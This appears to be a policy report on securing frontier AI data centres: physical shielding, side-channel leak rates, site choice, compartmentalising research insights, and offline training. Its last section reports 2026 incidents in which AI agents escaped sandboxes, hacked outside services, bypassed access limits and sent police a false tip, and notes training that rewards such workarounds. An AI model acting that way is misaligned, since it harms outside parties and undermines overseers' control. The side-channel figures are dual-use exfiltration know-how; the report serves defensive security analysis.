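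The walls, floor and ceiling of a SCIF form a continuous shell. The SL5 draft bans windows in red zones unless safety codes require them, and any such window must not open and must block light and radio signals. The draft also requires soundproofing to Sound Group 3 or 4. At Sound Group 3, the lower level, a person outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't make out the words. Ducts, pipes and cables must not leave gaps where they pass through the shell. Meeting this requirement takes much more work in a hall that has to get rid of hundreds of megawatts of heat than in an office.

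| Matter | Government SCIF | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Classified intelligence | The most important models and related secrets |
| Who approves the building | A government accrediting official | The company's own security chief or site security manager |
| Who may enter without an escort | People with the right government clearance | People with the company's highest clearance, with two present at all times |
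| Encrypted cables leaving the secure area | No special conduit required | Hardened or alarmed conduit for all traffic from weight enclaves |

Letting a company approve its own building is the weakest of these changes. The security chief works for managers who want the site open on time, and the draft leaves open whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Government officials don't lose revenue when a building fails inspection, although they interpret ICD 705 differently from one project to the next, according to the Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*.

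Under the draft, not every site would have to follow every SCIF rule. A company that fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys could adopt fewer of the rules than one that also fears sabotage, the theft of algorithmic insights or an AI system acting on its own. For example, soundproofing protects a conversation about a new training method, but terabytes of weights are too much data to leak through speech.

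Thiergart and colleagues' draft doesn't settle how to isolate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that serve more than one red zone. If two zones share a chilled-water loop, a saboteur can shut down both from one pump room, and the pipes may carry signals between the zones. Giving each zone its own systems would solve both problems but would mean buying more equipment and spare parts. The draft also leaves open whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

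### Signals that leave through walls, wires and pipes

The power that electronic equipment uses and the radio waves it emits both change with the work it is doing, so someone who records them may be able to infer what it is processing. TEMPEST is the American codename for work on this kind of leakage and the defences against it. An attacker who has planted software or hardware inside can also use these signals to send data out.

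MIRI collected published results on several of these routes. The last column of the table applies the rates to the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example.

| Route | Rate shown in tests | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Current drawn from the mains, controlled by software alone | 1 kilobit a second | About 500 years |
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kilobits a second | About 5 years |
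| Ultrasound through 6 metres of air | 180 kilobits a second | Nearly 3 years |
| Vibrations through 6 cm of steel | 17 megabits a second | About 11 days |

The fastest route needs special devices pressed against both sides of the steel, so the attacker must already have reached the wall. The slower routes are nearly useless for stealing weights but quite good for stealing encryption keys, because a 256-bit key would take only about a quarter of a second to send even at 1 kilobit a second. If the attacker had also recorded traffic protected by that key, they could then decrypt it.

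The highest possible rate of a hidden channel follows from the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S* ÷ *N*)

Here *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth, *S* is the signal strength and *N* is the noise strength. Metal shielding reduces *S*, and a jammer raises *N*. If the noise is about 1.6 million times stronger than the signal, even a band one gigahertz wide can carry only about 1 kilobit per second. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

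Power cables are harder to protect because a filter has to let the mains current through, and slow signals can pass with it. Pipes can also conduct signals, through the metal or the water inside. MIRI suggests connecting the pipes electrically to the enclosure wall so that the signals drain away.

MIRI estimates that the materials for a full set of such defences, not counting labour, would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers. One person produced the estimate in three weeks, and it is for a treaty inspector watching an untrusted owner rather than an owner keeping out spies. Even if the true cost were several times higher, money would probably not be the main obstacle at a site costing tens of billions of dollars. The SL5 draft calls for shielded racks around the most important models but leaves open whether the racks need to meet the full specification of the National Security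 Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency.

### Why an AI data centre makes an awkward SCIF

A one-gigawatt site with 400,000 chips, 32 to a cabinet, has 12,500 cabinets. Each needs power, cooling and network cables, and someone could hide something in any of them. SCIF rules can apply to a whole building, but a company that applies them at this scale has to inspect far more equipment than an agency does in a secure office.

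The builders are also in a hurry, and TechRadar's opinion piece *We're building the most critical infrastructure of our lifetimes* warns that they can trim physical security to meet a budget or a deadline without anyone objecting. A company can later hire more guards within a month, but it can't easily add a continuous metal shell around a hall full of working computers. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* therefore calls for security staff to take part before the owner buys the land.

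Building a facility can take more than 1,000 workers, as at Delta Forge 1. Any of them could leave a device in a wall or ceiling before the secure area opens, and the device would then be inside the area the guards protect.

Once an AI data centre is running, its hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to NIST. If 400,000 chips suffered interruptions at the rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the site would have about 190 a day. If a quarter of those needed an hour's work by a technician with two cleared people watching, the watchers would spend about 95 hours a day on this, which would take 17 full-time staff to cover seven days a week. A company that can pay for the site can afford them, so the cost of escorts is not a strong argument against SCIF rules. It is harder to find enough people the company can trust and to check every replacement part.

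Many of the parts come from abroad. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, AI data centres depend on some components made in China. An attacker could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before they arrive. Dependence on foreign suppliers also lets their governments slow repairs. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Harris and Harris predict in the Gladstone report that China would delay shipments of generators and transformers if it thought the United States was close to building superintelligence.

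Inspecting a sample of servers helps only if the tampering is widespread. If a fraction *p* of the servers contain a hidden device and inspectors take apart *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, assuming they never miss a device in a server they take apart. If 1% of servers have a device, taking apart 300 gives a 95% chance of finding one. But a spy may need only one device, and if one server in 10,000 has one, taking apart 300 gives a 3% chance.

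### The missing standard

NIST's July 2026 draft concludes that AI data centres lack established security standards and guidelines of their own. The draft leaves the perimeter, the building, the controls for power and cooling, and the people who work there to separate projects.

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including NIST's and ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a data centre that one company uses to train frontier models. It found that many of their basic rules still apply, but that they rarely require enough protection against electronic leakage outside classified settings. The standards also include too little guidance on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training so that they can restart after a fault. A thief can use a checkpoint as well as an engineer can, so the disks that hold it need as much protection as the finished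 weights.

It also finds that most standards position security equipment on the assumption that dangerous traffic crosses the boundary of the data centre. In a training site, the heaviest traffic runs between processors inside the building, where there may be nowhere to inspect it. Someone who gets past the guards and plugs into that internal network could avoid much of the monitoring.

IAPS consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concluded that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It also concluded that today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against people who measure their emissions. Independent researchers find this hard to check because manufacturers keep the chip designs secret. That secrecy may hide flaws from people who would report them as well as from attackers.

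IAPS also argues that companies will spend too little on security because others bear part of the losses from a breach. It recommends a standard that starts with current good practice and later rises to the level needed to defend against states. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) goes further, calling for federal minimum requirements for physical security.

All this work is better evidence about the rules than about how the buildings are actually guarded, because a company may do much more than any standard requires or may follow a standard badly.

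### Renting space beside a foreign company

Many companies don't control the whole building that houses their servers. In colocation, several companies rent space in one data centre and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, report that more than 90% of public data centres work this way, though these centres provide only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity.

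They worry that an American developer's servers could stand one rack away from those of a Chinese company, which Chinese law can compel to help the intelligence services. A tenant has a legitimate reason to enter the building, install equipment and send in technicians. Short-term local contractors also replace servers regularly. Any of these people could plant a listening device near another tenant's rack or swap in an altered part. Landlords rarely reveal who else is renting, so the developer may not know about the risk.

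The risk is growing in South-East Asia, where Chinese and American companies are both looking for space and almost none is vacant. Shah and Feldman accept that tampering is possible anywhere but think it is easier outside the United States.

Sharing a building also allows attacks that don't require a spy in the room. NIST warns that one tenant may recover another's data from a chip's memory if the operator fails to clear that memory between jobs. A hostile tenant could also disturb its neighbours by manipulating its own power use or heat.

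Shah and Feldman give no case in which a spy stole a model through colocation. The danger is probably smaller for the largest training sites, because a developer that needs hundreds of megawatts often takes the whole building. The danger is greater for copies of a model that serve customers from rented space around the world. A developer can reduce it by renting a whole hall with its own entrance, or by asking who the other tenants are before signing.

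The United States has done little about this. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify who used their servers to train AI. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required companies to keep model weights and other companies' data on separate servers. Neither is now in effect. In early 2026 the Trump administration shelved a draft measure restricting Chinese equipment in American data centres, to avoid antagonising Beijing.

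### A remote campus, a military base or the edge of a city

The security of a site also depends on its neighbours. In 2024 US officials shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming because they feared it could be used for spying. An AI developer can investigate the current neighbours before choosing a site, but it can't control who buys the nearby land later unless it buys that land itself.

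| Point | Remote campus | Military base | Edge of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping strangers away | Easy: few people have a reason to be nearby | Easiest: the base already has a guarded perimeter | Hard: roads and other buildings come close |
| Blending in | Poor | The base is obvious, the building's purpose less so | Good among similar buildings |
| Getting help | Slow | Fast, if the forces there have the task | Fast for police and fire crews |
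| Finding staff | Hard | Depends on the nearest town; entry rules may exclude some | Easy |
| Power lines | Often few | Often sized for a smaller load | Usually more, but other users compete for them |

The entries are judgements about typical sites, and a particular site may differ. For example, a base can be close to a city, and a remote campus can have its own power station.

On a remote campus, guards can see a stranger from far off, and land is cheap enough to keep the public well away from the building. There is also no ordinary street nearby where someone could park a van full of listening equipment. But a huge, isolated building is easy to notice, including from space, and Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that the largest campuses will become high-value targets in war. Help may also be far away. If the nearest police station is 60 kilometres away, officers driving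 at 100 kilometres an hour need 36 minutes to arrive. The site's own guards have to hold out until then, or the owner has to keep a larger force there permanently.

The owner of a remote site must also persuade technicians to live nearby or fly them in. In a small town, residents may notice a visitor who asks too many questions, but the visitor can easily find out who works at the only large employer. If the site depends on two power lines that follow the same route, one team can cut both in a night. Backup generators help if fuel lorries can still reach the site.

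A military base already has guards and a reason for secrecy. Armed forces can respond to threats that a private guard can't legally or practically handle, such as a drone. But they may have other duties during a crisis, when the data centre is most likely to need them. A base also attracts attacks, which is a risk for Stargate UAE because it is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The developer would depend on the government for access and might have to keep out foreign researchers. Power could be the largest difficulty, because few bases were built to deliver close to a gigawatt to one building.

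A data centre near a city can be one of many, so an attacker would need to work out which building mattered. The area around Frankfurt has 76 data centres, according to DW. Staff, spare parts and emergency services are close by, but so are apartments overlooking the fence, and the owner may have only a few metres between the wall and a public road. Frankfurt's internet exchange handles more than 17 terabits of traffic a second at peak times. A fast connection to it is valuable for serving customers, but an air-gapped training site has no use for one.

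For training, a military base with enough electricity is probably the best protection against thieves and intruders, followed by a remote campus. The campus could be the better choice if the main concern is a missile attack in a war that already involves the base. A city site makes most sense for models that serve the public, because their weights are exposed to other risks anyway.

The SL5 draft allows researchers to stay in San Francisco even if the computers are moved elsewhere. This makes hiring easier, but their office becomes a red zone too, with its own guards, shielding and locked doors in the middle of a city.

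## Keeping knowledge divided inside the organisation

Guards can check what researchers carry out of a building, but not what they remember. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a finding that changed how developers train language models. It said that, for a given amount of computing, they should train a smaller model on more data. That advice fits in less than 100 bytes, and the two-terabyte model from the earlier examples is at least 20 billion times larger. An egress limit that made stealing that model take about 100 years would let the advice out in less than a fifth of a second.

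### Why ideas are harder to isolate than weights

RAND's standard requires model weights to stay on servers and off laptops from level 2 upwards, which removes a class of attacks. No similar rule works for a training recipe, because a thief who can't copy the code may still steal a document that describes the recipe or get one of its developers to reveal it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks: its size and complexity, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Some insights are fairly safe by nature, such as a custom training system that may need tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise. But the RAND team found no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

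Staff also take insights with them when they leave. A company can take back a departing researcher's laptop and remind them of their NDA, but the researcher may not realise that something they know is a company secret. The known cases of theft mostly involve files. In January 2026, for example, a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. But court cases are a poor guide to how often insights leak in conversation, because conversations usually leave no evidence.

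### RAND's five levels for insights

The RAND team's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; private AI tools for internal testing | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; encrypted devices and channels; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
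| ISL3 | Formal compartments; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; shielded and soundproofed rooms; limits on travel and remote work | Large |
| ISL5 | Isolated facilities; government-style clearance; no remote work on insights | Very large, and may need government help |

The RAND report illustrates the levels with the example of a company whose secret recipe lets it train models with much less computing power than its rivals. Dr Chen, who works on another team choosing training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1 the company's systems are better protected, but any employee who logs in can still open the recipe.

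At ISL2, an employee with a question about the recipe has her manager ask the recipe team's leader, who sends a summary that answers it. This depends on people's judgement, because no technical control stops the leader from sending more. ISL3 gives each compartment a codeword and its own NDA. A researcher cleared for the recipe writes the summary, and a monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. Someone collecting secrets from many compartments would trigger many such alerts.

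At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer. Dr Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked, and her computer tracks any file she makes from it. An attacker who controlled every server in her compartment couldn't read the recipe, because the other compartment uses different encryption keys. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator, a security officer reviews the answer, and staff hand it over on a drive under a two-person rule.

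The large burdens on staff and their research begin at ISL4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL3 to slow work noticeably, but they compare it with what defence contractors already do. At ISL4, researchers may work remotely only from approved fixed locations and must get approval for foreign travel. Those with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose any relationship that a foreign intelligence service might exploit. The company reviews their papers and blog posts, and guards may search them when they leave a secure area. ISL5 also requires security clearance under a single country's system and may require staff to live on or beside the site. Nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields.

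The evidence for the upper levels is mainly expert opinion. The twenty specialists at RAND's May 2025 workshop largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly thought soundproofing and shielding were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money. Only one of the twenty listed expertise in AI research, so the group was better qualified to judge the threats than the effect of the rules on research.

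### What companies have done

Most of what is known about OpenAI's internal restrictions comes from the press. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced "information tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarises that report, employees could work only on projects they had specific clearance for. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, only people with access to the project could discuss it with the team. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that OpenAI vetted staff more strictly and that the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI said it was investing heavily in security and denied that it was responding to a particular breach.

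Reporting from late 2026 suggests that the tents covered only part of the company's work. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that it stored most of its code in a single repository, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Anyone who could access the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights.

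Both accounts may be accurate, and some of the sources may have been describing older arrangements. Even so, a repository that shows staff projects they don't need to see falls short of ISL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought many developers probably already met the first two levels, but the Reuters account is evidence that one of the largest did not do so consistently. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and reached the shared repository through them. In August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

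Dividing up the code does little to protect a meeting where executives discuss several projects. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, soundproof walls would not have helped, because the recorder was already inside the room, but RAND's ISL4 ban on outside devices in secure areas might have helped.

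Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, says little publicly about its research. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the company discouraged staff from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles and asked job candidates to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before entering its offices. These rules limit what outsiders learn, but they don't show whether the company divides knowledge among its own staff.

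Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published more, but mostly about weights. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 describes a rule requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, and it excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats the company's safeguards are meant to stop. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security levels based on RAND's scale for weights. The main source on how DeepMind handles insights is an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on current and former researchers, that the company could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

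Under an agreement from October 2026, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic says employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). The company said that architectures had a high risk of leaking, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story.

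Later that month a start-up called Cathedral Systems claimed to have hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic mentioned only business contacts and basic account records when it described the stolen data. Whichever account is right, a company that restricts its code and documents also has to restrict the chat channels where people discuss them. OpenAI had a similar breach in 2023, when a hacker got into Slack channels that were open to the whole company.

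### What divided knowledge costs

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. If 500 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. If only 25 know it, the chance is about 12%. By the same arithmetic, restricting access also makes mistakes less likely to be found. If each person with access to a piece of code has a 1% chance of noticing a serious error in it, 500 people will almost certainly find it, but 25 people have only a 22% chance.

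These numbers are illustrative and probably overstate the loss, because the 25 people who keep their access usually know the code best, and most of the other 475 would never have read it. But an outsider sometimes recognises a problem from another field, which is one reason scientists at Los Alamos resisted compartmentalisation during the Second World War.

Dr Chen's summary shows a less obvious drawback. The more strictly a company separates its teams, the more it depends on people asking the right questions about work they can't see. The summary answers the question she asked, but if the recipe also fails on a kind of data she didn't think to mention, the person answering her may not know that this matters to her. She might have noticed the problem if she had seen the whole recipe.

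Teams may also repeat one another's failed experiments if the company keeps those failures secret. It has reason to do so, because a rival could save months by learning which experiments failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme for analysing the workshop discussions counts knowing what does not work as part of an insight. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that tenting at OpenAI frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. That is plausible, but it is second-hand, and neither the article nor RAND's study puts a figure on the lost work.

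Safety research may suffer more than other work, because it often depends on details that companies most want to hide. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. Investigators at OpenAI used them to work out how its agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hindustan Times, some staff at AI companies discussed new designs that summer to let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps.

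People can object to such a design only if they know about it. One of OpenAI's safety researchers proposed to colleagues that companies should avoid it, in a Slack channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist. In a strictly compartmentalised company, the researcher might never have heard of the design. Most of the people who knew about it would have been building it, and they had the most reason to want it to succeed. A company can reduce this risk by clearing some safety researchers for every compartment, but a spy would then have good reason to recruit one of them. ISL5 would forbid this arrangement for the most sensitive compartments.

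Strict rules also make it harder to hire. Many AI researchers come from universities and are used to discussing their work, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open culture partly to attract them. A researcher who can choose between several employers may not accept travel approval and publication reviews, let alone living on site. A company that adopts ISL4 on its own could lose people to a rival with looser rules, and those people would take its insights with them. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition was so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

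### Vetting and unfair suspicion

RAND's ISL3 calls for background checks on people in sensitive roles and for software that flags changes in each employee's normal behaviour. Spies are rare, so most alarms will be false. In a company of 2,000 people with two spies, a system that flags 90% of spies and 2% of everyone else would flag about 40 innocent employees and, on average, 1.8 spies, so only about 4% of those flagged would be spies.

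Investigators need some way to shorten such a list, and nationality is an easy criterion to use. City AM reports growing concern about xenophobia in the technology industry, where many of Silicon Valley's engineers are of Asian descent. The exclusion would be formal at ISL5, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit the most sensitive insights to people cleared by one country, such as the United States, and would not routinely share them with foreign staff.

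Two recent criminal cases, against the OpenAI engineer and the former Google employee, involve alleged or proven links to foreign governments. Foreign ties also matter because a government can threaten relatives who live under its control. But a nationality rule would not have excluded two of the insider spies RAND cites: Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because of her political views, and Robert Hanssen, who sold secrets to Moscow. Both were American citizens with security clearances.

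A rule based on nationality treats everyone from a country alike, however strong or weak their ties to it. Checks on debts, outside employment and contact with foreign officials address the risk more directly, and a company can apply them to everyone. Using these checks instead of a nationality rule also avoids driving out foreign-born researchers who have done nothing wrong, and who might then take what they know to a competitor.

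### Protecting only the most important insights

Most of these drawbacks depend on how much information a company restricts, so a common reply is that companies should guard a few insights very strictly and let staff discuss the rest. OpenAI's separate repositories and Anthropic's exception for model architecture resemble this approach.

RAND's estimate of algorithmic progress gives a rough way to judge what deserves protection. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a secret technique that cuts it by a factor of *k* is worth a lead of

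lead = 8 months × log₂(*k*)

A technique that reduces the computing needed by a fifth (*k* = 1.25) equals about two and a half months of average progress. One that halves it equals eight months, and one that cuts it to a tenth equals more than two years. These are rough guides because the eight-month figure is a historical average. Even so, a company could probably stop guarding most small improvements, because rivals will soon find equivalents.

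It is hard to know *k* early enough. A team can test an idea on a small model with little compute, but the gain may shrink or grow when the company trains a large one. By then the engineers who run the training, and often many others, have had to learn how the idea works. If managers instead restrict every idea that might prove important, most of the drawbacks of secrecy return.

The historical evidence on whether companies can recognise their most valuable ideas is mixed. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, having tested it mainly on translation. That year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, five years before it helped make ChatGPT usable. But publishing was normal at the time, so these cases do not show that managers tried to identify the important ideas and failed.

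OpenAI recognised the value of o1 before its release and restricted access to the project, which protected the details for a while. But once the model went on sale in late 2024, everyone could see that training a model to reason at length worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its own reasoning model in January 2025. OpenAI accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek worked out independently. Either way, compartments inside OpenAI could not have kept the basic idea secret after the launch.

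A company can identify some of its important insights in advance, but probably not all. It could restrict access to a promising result as soon as a test shows a large gain, then review the restriction every few months and lift it once rivals have caught up or the gain has disappeared. This would miss ideas whose value nobody sees at first, but it would still reduce what a thief could get. Insights are worth protecting even if some of them leak, unlike weights, which are useful to a thief only as a nearly complete copy.

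A rule that guards a whole category, such as model architecture, is simpler because staff can apply it without predicting an idea's value. But it can protect the wrong things. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to techniques that improve a model after its main training, since these are often cheap enough for a small team to use on a model that anyone can download. A rule that covers only architecture would leave those techniques open to everyone in the company.

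## Training models without internet access

The measures described so far mostly stop outsiders from getting in or staff from taking something out. A developer that trains AI agents also has to contain the agents themselves, which run on its own computers and have permission to write and execute code. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their agents had acted on outside systems without permission, and responded by cutting off some of their work from the live internet.

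### An attacker that starts inside

An egress limit can protect a model's weights because a thief who finds a way in still has to get terabytes out, but it does almost nothing to stop the model from breaking into someone else's server. A model acting as an agent is already inside and may need to send very little. A 500-byte command to an outside website would pass through even the strictest limit in the earlier examples in less than a second.

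An agent also gets many tries, because developers repeat its tasks during reinforcement learning. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way out on each attempt, a run of a million attempts would have a 63% chance of including at least one escape. If the escape helped the model finish its task, training would make the model more likely to try it again. Anthropic is now removing or fixing training environments that reward a model for working around the limits on its tools, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

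In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that its previous models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, whereas a newer one often kept trying. A sandbox that held for years may have held only because the models inside didn't try to get past its limits. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI as now wanting the boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

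Containment also has to protect outsiders, and isolating a model from its developer's own systems does not do this if the model can still reach the internet. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity evaluations on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. But an evaluation environment built by another company was misconfigured and left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models then gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

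### A sandbox or an air gap

Unlike an air gap, a sandbox leaves the cable to the outside plugged in and relies on software to control what passes. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, a Czech report of a talk by the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan, applies this distinction to OpenAI's July incident. According to Vaughan, the isolation was an "internet off" setting on a shared cloud computer, so it was never an air gap.

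| Point | Sandbox on connected hardware | Air gap |
|---|---|---|
| What separates the agent from the internet | Software rules | The absence of any cable or radio link |
| Effect of one wrong setting | The agent may get online at once | The agent may reach other machines inside the gap |
| Other ways to fail | Flaws in the software that enforces the rules | Drives, forbidden devices, side channels |
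| Where researchers can work | Anywhere the company allows | Only at sites on the isolated network |
| Getting logs and results out | Easy, over the existing network | By one-way link or on drives |

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted sandboxing. OpenAI blocks its models from the live internet during training, but after the July incident it kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication (checking the identity of people and programs), according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that OpenAI currently considers complete isolation unfeasible because some monitoring and testing requires outside connections. Anthropic has also announced limits on access rather than physical separation.

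### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI immediately paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and later restored them case by case. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the new rules, which included stronger sandboxes and network boundaries that a single compromised program could not open.

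On 20 September a model in training escaped again, reaching an outside chatbot through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October. This escape is more relevant to offline training than the July incident because the model found a way out of the "offline world" that OpenAI had built to replace the live internet, according to the company's 23 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

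OpenAI described the new arrangements the same day in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had tested them by having teams of agents, powered by its models with the strongest hacking skills, look for ways out. The tests still found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has used to strengthen its defences. The company says its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect. OpenAI has made such testing part of its safety cases, the arguments and evidence it uses to decide whether a training run can go ahead.

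The tests are better evidence than a design document because the testers resembled the programs the barrier has to contain. But OpenAI designed the barrier, chose the testers, reported the result and has the most to gain from resuming training, so an independent check would be stronger evidence.

Anthropic adopted its own restriction in a similar way. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing transcripts and found that Claude might have reached the internet. It also paused some training over the summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's post, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The statement describes models that used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive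 forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its earlier incidents.

With that report, Anthropic extended its internet cutoff to all internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cutoff is not reported to cover training, although Anthropic is also reviewing transcripts from its training environments. OpenAI's rule goes further because it covers the training of all its frontier models.

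A developer may be slow to notice that something has gone wrong, as one of Anthropic's cases shows. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody acted on it. Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September, 72 days later. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

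### How a model learns to browse offline

Developers gave models internet access in training because customers want agents that can search the web, fill in forms and use applications, and a model gets better at these tasks by practising them. A model trained offline needs something else to practise on.

OpenAI replaces the live internet with a large collection of web pages that it has saved and indexed. Agents still have web browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but each agent runs in a closed space with no internet connection. An agent can exchange messages only with other agents that OpenAI has approved. Its searches return results from the collection, and links open the saved pages.

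The company has to collect the pages in advance because a browser must send a request to load a live page, and an agent can put anything into that request. A data diode pointing inwards could keep the collection up to date without letting anything out, but only if someone outside decided which pages to send. Storage is a smaller problem, since a billion pages at 100 kilobytes each take up 100 terabytes, which would fit on five large hard drives.

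Making the copies behave like real websites is harder. A saved page is enough for reading a news article but can't take a booking, so someone has to build a working imitation, which can break. In one of Anthropic's cases, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. If the model had had no internet access, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

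These restrictions apply to the models, so OpenAI's researchers can presumably still connect to the data centres remotely. This makes offline training much less burdensome than an air gap, but the sandbox has to keep the agents away from every connection that serves the staff.

OpenAI presents the rule as temporary, lasting until safeguards improve enough to justify wider access. It justifies the rule by the current state of alignment research (work on making models do what their developers intend), monitoring, and the security of the internet's infrastructure. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, notes that the company did not specify how much improvement would be enough. Infrastructure security is largely beyond OpenAI's control because it depends on how well thousands of other organisations protect their systems. Anthropic's condition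 is that it can establish that its own safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Each company will judge for itself whether it has met its condition, unless the outside evaluators now entering some of these companies are given a role in the decision.

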